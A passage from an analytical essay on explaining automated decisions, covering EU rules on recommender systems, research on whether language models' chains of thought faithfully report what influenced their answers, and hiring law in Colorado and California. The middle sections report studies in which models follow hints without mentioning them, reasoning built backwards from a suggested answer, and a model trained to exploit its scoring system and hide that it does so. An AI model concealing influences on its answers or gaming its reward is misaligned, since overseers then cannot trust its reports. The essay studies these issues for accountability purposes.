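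These results may also be out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) repeated earlier audits of TikTok's recommendations. An audit published in 2022 had found that following an account affected the feed most, but in the new tests, run in January and February 2025, watch time had the strongest effect. Part of the difference may come from the method, because TikTok's records, obtained under the GDPR, suggested that the system sometimes ignored likes and follows from the automated test accounts. Still, a platform's list of main parameters can go out of date as easily as an audit, and users can't tell from the terms and conditions whether it has.

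A control that works may help a user who wants to stop seeing diet clips more than an accurate explanation of why they appear. In *When 'For You' Isn't for You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared TikTok's controls by making copies of an account with the same history and using a different control on each copy. They found that marking a video "Not Interested" was the most effective way to tell TikTok about unwanted content, but the button is hard to find. Once accounts stopped using it, the unwanted topic often took over their feeds again.

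### How companies and auditors read the rules

Reviglio and Fabbri looked at what Instagram and TikTok had published by 2024. Instagram had a page for each of its recommender systems, with details of the signals it used. TikTok described its parameters in its help centre. Both companies' terms and conditions linked to these explanations instead of including them, which may not satisfy Article 27. Users could filter out certain words or hashtags and switch to a feed that wasn't personalised, but they couldn't change how much any parameter counted.

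The Act's yearly audits should show whether such arrangements comply. *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) compared the first round and found that companies had largely set their own standards. TikTok took "main parameters" to mean broad categories of signals, while Snap took them to mean the primary factors that determine a system's output. YouTube and X didn't define the term. Pinterest considered a control "directly and easily accessible" if it first appeared in a pop-up and users could then reach it with one click. Snap required only that the tools be available to all users, and TikTok removed its definition of the phrase from the published report.

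The auditors' methods differed as much as the definitions.

| Service | How the auditor checked users' control over recommendations |
|---|---|
| YouTube | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings |
| Pinterest | Read code and documents to see whether opting out of profiling affected the main parameters |
| Snap | Checked whether the company had tested and approved a sample of systems under its own policies |
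| Facebook | Read the company's description of the system and a sample of changes |
| X | Planned tests but couldn't carry them out for lack of resources |

Only YouTube's auditor appears to have checked whether the settings changed what users saw. Chapman rates this approach the most robust and suggests that other auditors adopt it. He also found little sign that auditors had used the companies' own data on user behaviour, although platforms routinely test how people respond to a new button or menu. Auditors could use such data to measure how many users find the feed that doesn't use profiling and how many give up looking.

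### The Bits of Freedom case and enforcement

Facebook's auditor accepted that the platform's controls were easily accessible but did not explain why. A Dutch court later took a stricter view when Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, sued Meta over how Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling. Users had to search for the option, and reopening either app returned them to the profiled feed.

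On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled for Bits of Freedom in urgent proceedings. It ordered Meta to make the option directly and easily accessible to Dutch users and to keep their choice, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day it didn't comply, up to €5 million. In the court's view, a choice that doesn't last is incompatible with the Act's aim of giving users real control. Meta said it would appeal. The judgment doesn't prove the auditor wrong, since the apps may have changed between the audit and the trial, but it shows that a finding of compliance depends heavily on who interprets "directly and easily accessible". It also shows that accurate descriptions of both feeds don't prevent a company from steering nearly all users to one of them.

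The Commission is the main enforcer for very large services and can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover. In June 2025 it accepted legally binding commitments from the online marketplace AliExpress, including more transparency about its recommender systems. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data, but not for how X described its recommender system. In February 2026 the Commission provisionally found that TikTok's addictive design, including its highly personalised recommendations, broke the Act.

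The cases against X and TikTok therefore concerned researchers' access and the design of the service more than the wording of terms and conditions. That seems a sensible priority, because a better-written list of parameters would do little for a teenager who can't stop scrolling.

### Why an accurate description may reveal little

Users may be unable to predict their feeds even from a clear description of how a platform ranks content. Suppose an app discloses in its terms and conditions that it ranks clips by how likely a user is to watch them to the end. That description applies equally to a user who finishes cooking videos and gets recipes and to one who lingers on weight-loss videos and gets extreme diets.

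The legal scholar Paddy Leerssen develops this objection in *Algorithm Centrism in the DSA's Regulation of Recommender Systems* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), written while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act. He argues that a recommender system's results depend heavily on what people upload and how users respond. The system learns from users' behaviour, and its recommendations change that behaviour. Even engineers with full access struggle to predict the effects of their own design choices. Users see only their own feeds, so the public doesn't know what the system recommends overall or why.

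Leerssen therefore wants platforms to reveal what they recommend before anyone tries to explain the algorithm. He prefers the Act's requirement that very large platforms keep a public archive of the advertisements they carry and who saw them. He also thinks that focusing on the algorithm distracts from other design decisions. For example, critics attacked Facebook for giving "angry" reactions more weight than likes, but few asked whether it should have added an angry button at all. He doubts that many people will adjust abstract parameters, since they already shape their feeds by following and blocking accounts.

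Recent research supports his emphasis on results. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit in which automated accounts posed as three pairs of TikTok users, each a minor and an adult with the same interests, and collected 7,095 videos over ten days. The Act bans advertisements based on profiling minors, and the advertisements that TikTok itself sold showed no sign of such profiling. But influencers and brands also post promotional videos without paying TikTok to show them, and the Act doesn't count these as advertisements. TikTok matched such videos to the minors' interests five to eight times as strongly as it matched its own advertisements to the adults' interests. The sample is small, but observing feeds revealed a pattern that a list of the recommender's main parameters probably wouldn't have.

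Observing results showed that commercial videos reached minors according to their interests, but a regulator who wanted to stop this would also have to know how TikTok identifies such videos and what its system does with unlabelled ones. Leerssen's argument therefore supports starting with results more strongly than it supports not examining the algorithm.

### Choice instead of information

Some critics of disclosure would rather let users choose a different recommender system. Few people read terms and conditions, and an average consumer may not understand even a well-written summary of a complex ranking. The Act gives users some choice, but lets the platform decide nearly all the options. The only alternative it requires is a feed without profiling, and only from the largest services. Users have no right to, for example, a personalised video feed that leaves out diet clips.

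In 2020 a group of scholars led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed letting other companies rank what a platform shows its users. A shopper could then pick a service that showed only environmentally friendly products from a large marketplace. Lawmakers didn't adopt a proposed amendment to the Act that would have required very large platforms to open themselves to such services. Supporters point to banking, where EU rules let customers use other companies' payment and budgeting services with their existing accounts. The Digital Markets Act, a separate law on the largest technology companies, may allow outside recommender systems to some extent.

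It isn't clear who would pay for outside ranking services. If users had to subscribe, people with little money might be left with the platform's own ranking. An outside service might also need sensitive data about its users, which would create new privacy risks. Reviglio and Fabbri suggest changes that platforms could make themselves, such as letting users set what share of their feed is personalised. They report that Douyin, a Chinese video app, already lets users select topics and set how much each one counts.

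Users who can choose between two recommender systems still need to know how they differ to choose sensibly. As the Amsterdam case showed, a right to choose is of little use if the app hides the option or doesn't keep the user's choice. Disclosure and choice work best together, with tests to check that each setting does what the platform claims.

### Who can use the disclosures

The best defence of disclosure is that it can help oversight bodies examine a system, even if ordinary users don't read it. In *Regulating high-reach AI*, Söderlund, Engström and colleagues (2024) distinguish this from informing users and consider it more important, because some harms are visible only across many users. For example, no user could have discovered from their own feed that Facebook's recommendations had led to 64 per cent of decisions to join extremist groups on the platform. Journalists reported that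 figure in 2020 from internal company research.

Under Article 40, regulators and approved researchers can request internal data without waiting for a leak. Freshfields expects disputes over whether regulators' requests are necessary and how to protect trade secrets. It also notes that technical documents can be hard to understand on their own. The value of these powers will therefore depend on regulators' staff and expertise.

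Public descriptions help outsiders too. A regulator can compare the parameters in a company's terms and conditions with what its engineers say when questioned, and a journalist can ask why an important factor is missing. Mousavi and colleagues could show that TikTok gave false reasons only because TikTok had made specific statements about what users had done. Facebook's explanations offered much less to check because they were generic statements that few users would dispute, such as that the user was an adult living in the United States.

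Regulators should therefore require statements specific enough to be proved wrong. The man with the diet clip will probably never read the app's terms and conditions, but a researcher can test them. If the terms name watch time as the main parameter, the researcher can create two identical accounts, watch running videos to the end on one, skip them on the other, and count the diet clips that each receives.

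## Whether a language model can explain its own answers

Researchers could disprove some of TikTok's stated reasons because they ran the accounts and knew what each one had done. They have less evidence for checking a language model's stated reasons. If a model's output recommends refusing a loan and lists a short employment history as the reason, a reader can check whether the applicant's history is short, but not whether it affected the recommendation.

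### Where an explanation can come from

Suppose a bank gives the borrower's application to a language model, the model recommends a refusal, and an employee asks why. The model produces its reason as it produces any text, by predicting what comes next in the conversation, which now includes its recommendation. Nothing in this procedure checks the reason against the computation that produced the recommendation. A model can also argue for either result. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, had five models justify a decision and then the opposite decision about the same person.

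A model writes its chain of thought before its recommendation, so the steps become part of the input and can influence the recommendation, unlike a reason written afterwards. But the text doesn't show the huge number of calculations the model makes for every word, so the recommendation may depend on something the steps leave out.

Other methods measure the model instead of relying on what it writes. Input attribution estimates how much each part of the application contributed to the answer, for instance by deleting a sentence and seeing how the probability of "refuse" changes. Internal tracing follows the computation through the network. Training-data tracing looks for the documents that led the model to answer as it did.

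| Explanation | What someone needs to produce it |
|---|---|
| Reason given afterwards | One more question to the model |
| Chain of thought | A developer that shows it (several show only a summary) |
| Input attribution | Many runs of the model on altered inputs |
| Internal tracing | The model's weights and specialised tools |
| Training-data tracing | The weights and the training data |

*Making Sense of the Unsensible* (Herrera, 2025) separates faithfulness from truthfulness, which means agreement with the facts. The model's reason is truthful if the borrower's employment history really is short, but it is still unfaithful if her postcode decided the recommendation.

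### The hint test

Researchers usually can't tell what caused a model's answer, so they supply a cause. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to an option the model didn't choose, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

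Suppose the researchers ask 100 questions. With the hint, 40 answers switch to the hinted option, and the model's reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those 40. The score is 10 out of 40, or 25 per cent. The other 60 answers don't count because there is no sign that the hint affected them. Models sometimes answer the same question differently, so a few of the 40 may have switched by chance. If four did, a fairer score would be 10 out of 36, or about 28 per cent.

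Turpin and others introduced this approach in 2023. They added biasing features to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that these features systematically changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them. Veldanda describes a result from the 2023 study that is closer to a discrimination case. On questions about social stereotypes, models often gave a stereotyped answer and justified it without mentioning the characteristic that had led to it.

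Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought before answering. In 2025 Chen and others at Anthropic tested two of these models with six kinds of hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, did so 39 per cent of the time. When training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, it used them more, but its reasoning mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

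### Results on newer models

Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions from two standard exam sets. A hint changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often.

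These percentages depend on how researchers decide whether a model acknowledged a hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young compared two ways of scoring the same cases. In one, another language model judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. In the other, a program searched for keywords, and three language models voted on the cases where it found no keywords.

| Hint | Model judged reliance | Keywords, then a vote |
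|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's hidden data list this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Nearly every chain of thought mentioned the professor, but the stricter judge found that only about half treated the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. A bank's letter could similarly list a borrower's postcode among the facts in her file without telling her that it counted against her. The scoring method also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B came first by keywords and votes but seventh by the stricter judge.

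DeepSeek-R1's score of 39 per cent is especially uncertain because Young's two methods put it at 74.8 and 94.8 per cent. Young used more explicit hints than Chen and others, and the model may have changed between the studies.

Where a model mentions the hint matters more for an explanation requirement. In a rough keyword count, Young found a mention in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93 per cent of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that the hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4 per cent of cases and only in the answer in 0.5 per cent. A bank that copied the final answer into a letter and discarded the reasoning would usually lose the only mention of the hint.

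The newest measurements come from *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 post from the AI safety group Redwood Research. Anthropic had reported that hint-based tests no longer worked on some of its newer models because they had largely stopped using the hints. The post tested 30 models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and all of them still followed some wrong hints. The newer Claude models did so less often than the older ones that Chen and others had tested.

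All 30 models were more likely to acknowledge a wrong hint than a right one, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of the gap arises because a model that gets a right hint may work out the answer for itself, and so has no reliance on the hint to acknowledge. Its reasoning may happen to lead there, or it may have corrected its mistake on a second attempt anyway. The gap fell to about 21 points when the researchers counted any mention of the hint, and to 19 when they left out questions the model sometimes answered correctly without help. The results for right hints also come from few questions, in some cases fewer than 20 from one of the exams.

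The remaining gap is reassuring for a reviewer who only wants to catch mistakes, because a misleading influence is more likely to show up in the reasoning. It is less reassuring for a borrower, because her postcode might predict default quite accurately and still be something the bank shouldn't use.

GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often but rarely mentioned them. OpenAI, Google and, for its newer models, Anthropic show only a summary of a model's reasoning. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the reasoning left out the hint or only the summary did, and readers don't learn about it either way. Even the full reasoning may become less useful, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models.

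The Redwood researchers could not reproduce the published results for DeepSeek-R1 either. Claude 3 Opus, an older model, gave R1's reasoning a faithfulness score close to the published one, while Claude Opus 4.8 rated the same reasoning as much more faithful. In one case, R1 worked through a question about contract law, reached answer B, and noted that the question's hidden data confirmed it. Claude 3 Opus judged that R1 had relied on those data, while Opus 4.8 judged that the legal analysis would have led to B anyway. Both readings are defensible, so a regulator would have to define what a faithful explanation must include before setting a minimum score.

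### What a missing hint proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. Any readable explanation has to omit most of the calculations behind an answer, but what it includes may still be accurate.

Researchers took chains of thought that had failed the hint test and ran other tests on them. One test replaces the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changes, the reasoning had contributed to the original answer. In many settings, more than 20 per cent of the chains that had failed the hint test passed this one, and in one setting 60 per cent did.

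Another test measures how much of the hint's effect passes through the reasoning. Let $x$ be the question without the hint, $c$ the reasoning the model writes for it, and $c_h$ the reasoning it writes when it sees the hint. If $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted answer, the effect that passes through the reasoning is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[p_h(x,c_h)-p_h(x,c)\bigr]$$

Suppose the model gives the hinted answer a probability of 10 per cent after its ordinary reasoning. The researchers leave the hint out of the question but replace that reasoning with what the model wrote when it saw the hint, and the probability rises to 30 per cent. The hint has then added 20 percentage points through reasoning that doesn't mention it. Zaman and Srivastava found a clear effect of this kind for all three small models they tested with the professor hint, so the reasoning did influence the models' answers.

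This supports using chains of thought as evidence for researchers more than as explanations for the people affected. Suppose a manager's note leads a model to recommend refusing a loan, but its chain of thought cites only the borrower's short employment history. That reasoning may well have contributed to the refusal, but the borrower still doesn't learn about the note.

Zaman and Srivastava also let the models make repeated attempts. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would mention the hint reached almost 90 per cent for one model but stayed below 50 per cent for the other two. For hints hidden in formatting or data, extra attempts made little difference to any of the three. They take the rise as a sign that a single explanation often leaves out something the model can express. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13 per cent of independent attempts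 would also have an 89 per cent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16, and for a model that almost never mentioned it, that chance would stay near zero. The single-attempt rate is the one that matters to a borrower, because she gets only one letter.

A weakness of Zaman and Srivastava's own study is that the language model that judged whether reasoning mentioned a hint found only 31 per cent of the mentions that people found. They repeated the other tests on reasoning that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

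### Whether longer reasoning helps

Training models to reason at length before they answer seems to help. Zaman and Srivastava cite 2025 work by Chua and Evans in which such models scored higher on the hint test than ordinary models. Young cites another comparison with the same result, though it used only one kind of hint.

Among reasoning models, however, longer text does not indicate a more faithful explanation. Chen and others found that chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it. In Young's experiment, the model with the longest reasoning (a median of 3,818 tokens, or words and parts of words) scored 56.9 per cent, while GPT-OSS-120B used 951 tokens and scored 84.9 per cent. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* found no meaningful link with length either. Requiring a minimum length would therefore probably produce more text without making it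 more accurate.

### Measuring the influence of the input

Input attribution doesn't depend on the model's own explanation, but the methods used for credit scores are harder to apply to a language model. A credit model turns perhaps 20 features into one score. A language model might turn a 300-word application into a 200-word letter, producing one word at a time. Scoring each input word's influence on each output word would produce 60,000 numbers. A bank can simplify the task by measuring only how each input word affects the probability of "refuse", but it must still decide what it means for a word to be absent, since deleting "not", for example, reverses a sentence's meaning.

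Researchers can also use Shapley values to test a model's explanation of its own answer. Zaman and Srivastava describe CC-SHAP, a method that compares how much each input word influenced the answer with how much it influenced the explanation. If the borrower's postcode strongly influenced the refusal but had almost no influence on the stated reason, the reason would look doubtful.

The earlier results on post-hoc methods carry over to language models to different degrees.

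| Result | Does it extend to language models? |
|---|---|
| Only Shapley values meet Lundberg and Lee's three conditions | Yes, for a single number such as the probability of "refuse", once someone defines an absent word |
| Explanation methods disagree with each other | Krishna and colleagues found strong disagreement on text, but their model classified news articles and didn't write answers |
| In the worst case, SHAP shares say no more than a guess about how a score would respond to a change | The proof covers flexible neural networks, but it concerns features such as income that can rise or fall, and words can't |
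| Common explanations are uninformative if a model could be arbitrarily complex | Günther and colleagues proved this only for tabular data |

Whether the last result holds for text is an open question. The proof for SHAP relies on the fact that two random applicants almost never have exactly the same income or debt. But two written applications share many words, so an explanation of one might reveal something about the other.

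Bordt and colleagues' advice to test decisions directly carries over more easily. An auditor can change only the postcode in an application and run both versions many times. If the recommendation differs between the two versions more often than it does between identical copies, the postcode affects it, regardless of the explanation the model gives.

### Tracing the computation inside a model

Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for the steps that its explanation should describe. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using a method from a companion paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025).

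A single neuron in a language model often takes part in many unrelated tasks, so its activity is hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a second network, the replacement model, to imitate the original using 30 million "features", many of which stand for a recognisable concept such as Texas. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of how the features influenced one another and removed the unimportant features. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they tested it by suppressing or adding features in the original model and checking whether the output changed as they expected from the graph.

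For example, when given a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude correctly answered "Austin". The graph showed one route from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a more direct one from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate step was real even though the model had never written it down.

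They also asked the model to add 36 and 59. One group of features estimated that the sum was near 92, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ended in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. That method is correct, but the model hadn't used it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition through separate processes, and that it learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training data.

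The same gap seen in addition also appeared when the model reasoned about a suggested answer. In one example, it worked backwards from that answer and invented an intermediate result that would lead to it. A loan officer who writes "I think we should refuse this one, what do you think?" could get an analysis built backwards from the refusal.

Tracing can also expose an influence that a model has learned to conceal. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. The system favoured, for example, poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Training had also penalised the model for mentioning the flaws. The team found features related to the flaws that were active in nearly all of the model's conversations, and suppressing such features cut the probability of that extra verse from about 48 to 12 per cent.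 But the team knew about the hidden goal in advance, and an auditor of a bank's model wouldn't.

The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. The published examples are successes, and even in successful cases the method revealed only a small part of what the model did. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, says that developers don't understand how their models do most of what they do. A bank therefore couldn't use tracing to explain every refusal, though tracing can show that a particular explanation is wrong.

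### Tracing an answer back to the training data

Training-data tracing asks how a model's output would change if the model had never seen a particular document. The most reliable way to find out is to train the model again without the document, which is far too expensive to do for each one. Influence functions estimate the effect from the finished model instead. The influence of a document $z$ on an output is roughly

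$$I(z)=-\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

Here $\nabla L(z)$ measures how the error on the document depends on the model's weights, and $\nabla f$ measures how the output depends on them. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the training error and has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 7 billion weights it would have 49 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

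In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) look for the training documents that influenced a text the model generated. They adjust the model slightly towards the text, then away from it, and measure which training documents it predicts better or worse as a result. They report better results than earlier methods, but describe finding the most influential training data as a fundamental open problem.

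*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes two ways to check such estimates. Researchers can retrain the model on random parts of its training data and see whether the estimates predict its new outputs, or test whether a method ranks documents known to support an answer above the rest. Retraining takes a lot of computing, even for research. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, it took about 5,700 hours on graphics processors.

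Repetition in the training data causes a further problem. If a thousand web pages contain the same fact, removing one barely changes the model, so each page can get an influence score near zero even though the model learned the fact from them.

Even a document with a high score may be the wrong kind of evidence. *Under the Influence* (2026) tested influence functions on language models' initial training data. The documents the functions identified were relevant on average, but didn't always contain the property the researchers were looking for. A document can score highly because it shares something else with the output. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions unstable and inaccurate on larger networks.

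*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the attribution method that supports the claim they want to make. Bordt and colleagues raised the same concern about banks that choose their own explanation method. Such a choice could matter in a dispute over whether a company owes a publisher money for training on its articles.

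Even a perfect method would be of little use to a borrower who was refused a loan. It might show that the model had learned from thousands of pages about employment and credit risk, but it wouldn't tell her which facts in her application affected the decision. The method is more useful to a developer who wants to find and remove the source of an unwanted behavior.

### Whether explanations differ between groups

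A bank could treat two groups of applicants equally in its decisions and still explain those decisions better to one of them. Veldanda cites earlier research that found this problem in post-hoc explanation methods, including an audit in which LIME's explanations were substantially more accurate for some protected groups than for others.

Veldanda's experiment used 80 scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments. Each had two versions that differed only in details, such as the person's name, that suggested a different gender, race, age or religion. The prompt stated the decision, so the five models only had to explain it. Veldanda compared the resulting 400 pairs of explanations by length, tone, vocabulary and number of distinct reasons.

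Veldanda reports significant disparities on every measure, but the main test is unsound. The test took the absolute difference within each pair, ignoring which explanation was longer, and checked whether the typical difference was above zero. Absolute differences are never negative, so almost any variation in wording would produce a significant result. The signed differences, which show the direction of the gap, are more informative.

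| Comparison | Pairs | Difference in words | Difference in distinct reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | 105 | +17.3* | +1.25* |
| Racial minorities compared with white people | 145 | −2.2 | +0.44 |
| Older people compared with younger people | 75 | −2.6 | −0.31 |
| Muslims compared with Christians | 40 | −14.2 | −1.55* |

The asterisks mark statistically significant results. Women got longer explanations than men, and Muslims got fewer reasons than Christians. Across all groups and measures in this part of the study, 4 of 25 tests were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. That is some evidence of a difference, but the result for religion comes from only eight scenarios, and nobody asked people whether the explanations were better or worse.

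The differences between models were clearer. The two explanations in a pair differed by an average of 74 words for Qwen3 32B and about 13 for Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen3 sometimes wrote fewer than ten words about one person and several paragraphs about the other. Veldanda told the two models with the largest differences to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain every decision in equal detail. Neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in length or tone.

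Some of this variation may have nothing to do with the names. Veldanda used a setting meant to remove randomness, but *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* found that DeepSeek-R1's outputs still varied widely at that setting. A bank checking its own letters should also run each application twice under the same name to see how much the explanation varies by chance.

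## Who must explain a decision made with a general-purpose model

A woman in Denver is one of 400 applicants for a warehouse manager job at a logistics company. The company uses recruiting software from a small vendor, which built it on a language model rented from a large AI developer. For each applicant, the software sends the model the CV, the job description and instructions, and the model returns a score out of 100 with a short comment. She scores 61 and ranks 212th. A recruiter reads the top 20 CVs, and the company rejects everyone else.

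When she asks why, no single organisation has the whole answer. The company chose to read only 20 CVs, the vendor wrote the instructions, and the AI developer trained the model and runs it.

### The duties that come with a hiring decision

Most explanation requirements depend on whether a decision was made about a person, so a law can protect her without mentioning language models. If she had applied in Germany, she could have relied on Article 86 of the AI Act, depending on the outcome of the dispute over when it takes effect. She would also have had a good case under the GDPR, because nobody read her CV.

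Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers decisions made from 1 January 2027. It applies to technology that processes personal data and produces scores, rankings or recommendations that "materially influence" a decision about employment, housing, lending or certain other matters. An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, and ranking is one of the Act's examples. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, a company must describe to them the decision and the part the software played in it. It must also tell them how to find out the software's name, version and developer and what kinds of personal data it used.

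The Act excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review. If the software had condensed each CV to five lines and the recruiter had rejected her after reading the summary, she might have no rights under the Act, even if it had left out her ten years running a warehouse.

It also excludes general chatbots if nobody markets or intends them for such decisions and the provider's terms prohibit that use. If the recruiter had pasted the CVs into an ordinary chatbot in breach of those terms, the exclusion arguably wouldn't help the company, because the recruiter intended to use the chatbot for a hiring decision.

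### What the employer could truthfully tell her

The Act requires the company to describe the software's role but doesn't mention reasons for the decision. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft published in August, would also require the company to give specific principal reasons, as lenders already must under federal law. If a score was one of the reasons, the company would have to disclose the score and the data behind it. The draft also covers inferences. In one example, an employer rejects an applicant because of her socioeconomic status, which its system inferred from her employment history and location, and the employer has to tell her so.

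Under the draft, "credit score and length of employment" is specific enough, but the applicant doesn't learn what was wrong with either. "Length of residence" on an American credit notice has the same weakness.

The logistics company could safely write something like this: "We used software containing a language model to score 400 CVs against the job description. Yours scored 61. Our recruiter read only the 20 highest-scoring CVs, and the lowest of those scored 78." Every statement in that letter can be checked against the company's records. She would also learn that she lost to other applicants rather than falling below a fixed standard, so the same CV might have succeeded in a weaker field.

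The letter doesn't explain why she scored 61. Suppose the model's comment was "limited leadership experience". The company could truthfully report that the software produced this comment, but not that limited leadership experience caused the low score, because the reasons a language model generates often leave out factors that influenced its output.

A test would give the company better grounds. The vendor could run her original CV 50 times, then 50 times with more leadership experience, then 50 times with a two-year career gap filled in. The results might look like this (the figures are invented).

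| Version of the CV | Average score | Runs scoring 78 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64 | 3 of 50 |
| More leadership experience | 65 | 4 of 50 |
| No career gap | 79 | 28 of 50 |

The company could then tell her that the gap had lowered her score substantially, regardless of the model's comment. If she had taken the two years off to look after a child, she might also have some basis for a discrimination claim.

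The first row matters too, because language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same CV can get different scores. In three of the 50 runs, her score reached that of the last applicant whose CV the recruiter read. Freiesleben and colleagues reason about equally good models that disagree. Applied to these runs, their reasoning implies that a single run has at least a 6 per cent chance of being wrong about her. That leaves modest doubt about her result, but an applicant who reached 78 in half the runs could fairly say that luck had decided their case.

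### The records an explanation needs

Such a test is possible only if someone can recreate what happened. Piernot observes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation with the duty to explain often doesn't hold the evidence. Companies commonly log the inputs and outputs of an AI service, but not the model version, the prompt, the documents the system retrieved or the thresholds it applied. Providers also update or replace the models they host. If the applicant complains in April about a decision made in January, the vendor may run her CV again and get 74. Without a record of the version, nobody can tell whether the model changed, the instructions changed or the difference is due to chance.

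*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) calls a full record of this kind "decision–action lineage". It runs from the source data through retrieval and the model's output to the decision and its effects. In the applicant's case, it might contain the following.

| Record | Who would probably hold it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The text the software extracted from her CV | Vendor | The software dropped the second page |
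| The full prompt | Vendor | An instruction told the model to prefer unbroken careers |
| Retrieved documents | Vendor or employer | The model used last year's job description |
| Model version and settings | Vendor and AI developer | Whether a new run is a fair repeat of the old one |
| The model's raw output | Vendor | The vendor's software adjusted the score afterwards |
| All 400 scores and the cut-off | Employer | How close she came |
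| What the recruiter opened, and when | Employer | Whether anyone looked at her CV |

The vendor and the employer can get most of these records, and some of the most likely causes of a bad result are in the prompt or the retrieved documents. The split between provider and deployer is therefore a smaller obstacle than it first appears. The vendor can repeat the decision without seeing the model's weights, but the AI developer has to keep the old version running or be able to restore it, because a version number is of little use if the vendor can't run that version.

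Colorado's Act covers only part of this list. Developers must keep version identifiers, changelogs and notices of important updates for three years. Deployers must keep whatever they reasonably need to show that they complied, which may include version identifiers. The Act doesn't mention prompts or retrieved documents, and it doesn't require anyone to keep an old model available. Keeping everything also has a drawback, since the company would be storing the CVs of 399 people who may prefer that it delete them.

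Under the draft rules, a developer's instructions should explain, where appropriate, how to determine the main factors behind a particular output. Fisher Phillips, an American employment law firm, concludes that an employer couldn't use a hiring tool whose vendor can't supply the reasons for its outputs. A strict reading might rule out most tools built on language models, though under a more practical reading, results from repeated tests like those above would be enough.

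The Act places few duties on the AI developer at the start of the chain. A company that makes a component doesn't count as a developer if someone builds the component into a decision tool without the company's actual knowledge. A company that does count must provide documentation only for tools marketed, configured or licensed for such decisions. The draft rules require the vendor to obtain the AI developer's documents "to the extent possible" and pass them on, but the developer of a general-purpose model may not have had to write any.

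### When a recruiter signs off

The company might argue that its recruiter made the decision. California's rules on automated decisions, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, give this argument more weight than Colorado's Act does. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), California's rules apply only if a business makes a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

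If the logistics company were in California, its recruiter might meet that test for the 20 people whose CVs she read, but she couldn't meet it for the woman in 212th place, whose CV she never opened. The rules could therefore apply to the same software for one applicant and not for another. An employer could try to avoid the rules by having someone click through all 400 CVs, but merely approving the ranking wouldn't meet the test because it involves no analysis.

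| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations covered | Any size, including nonprofits | Businesses with about $28 million in yearly revenue, data on at least 100,000 people or households, or most of their revenue from selling or sharing data |
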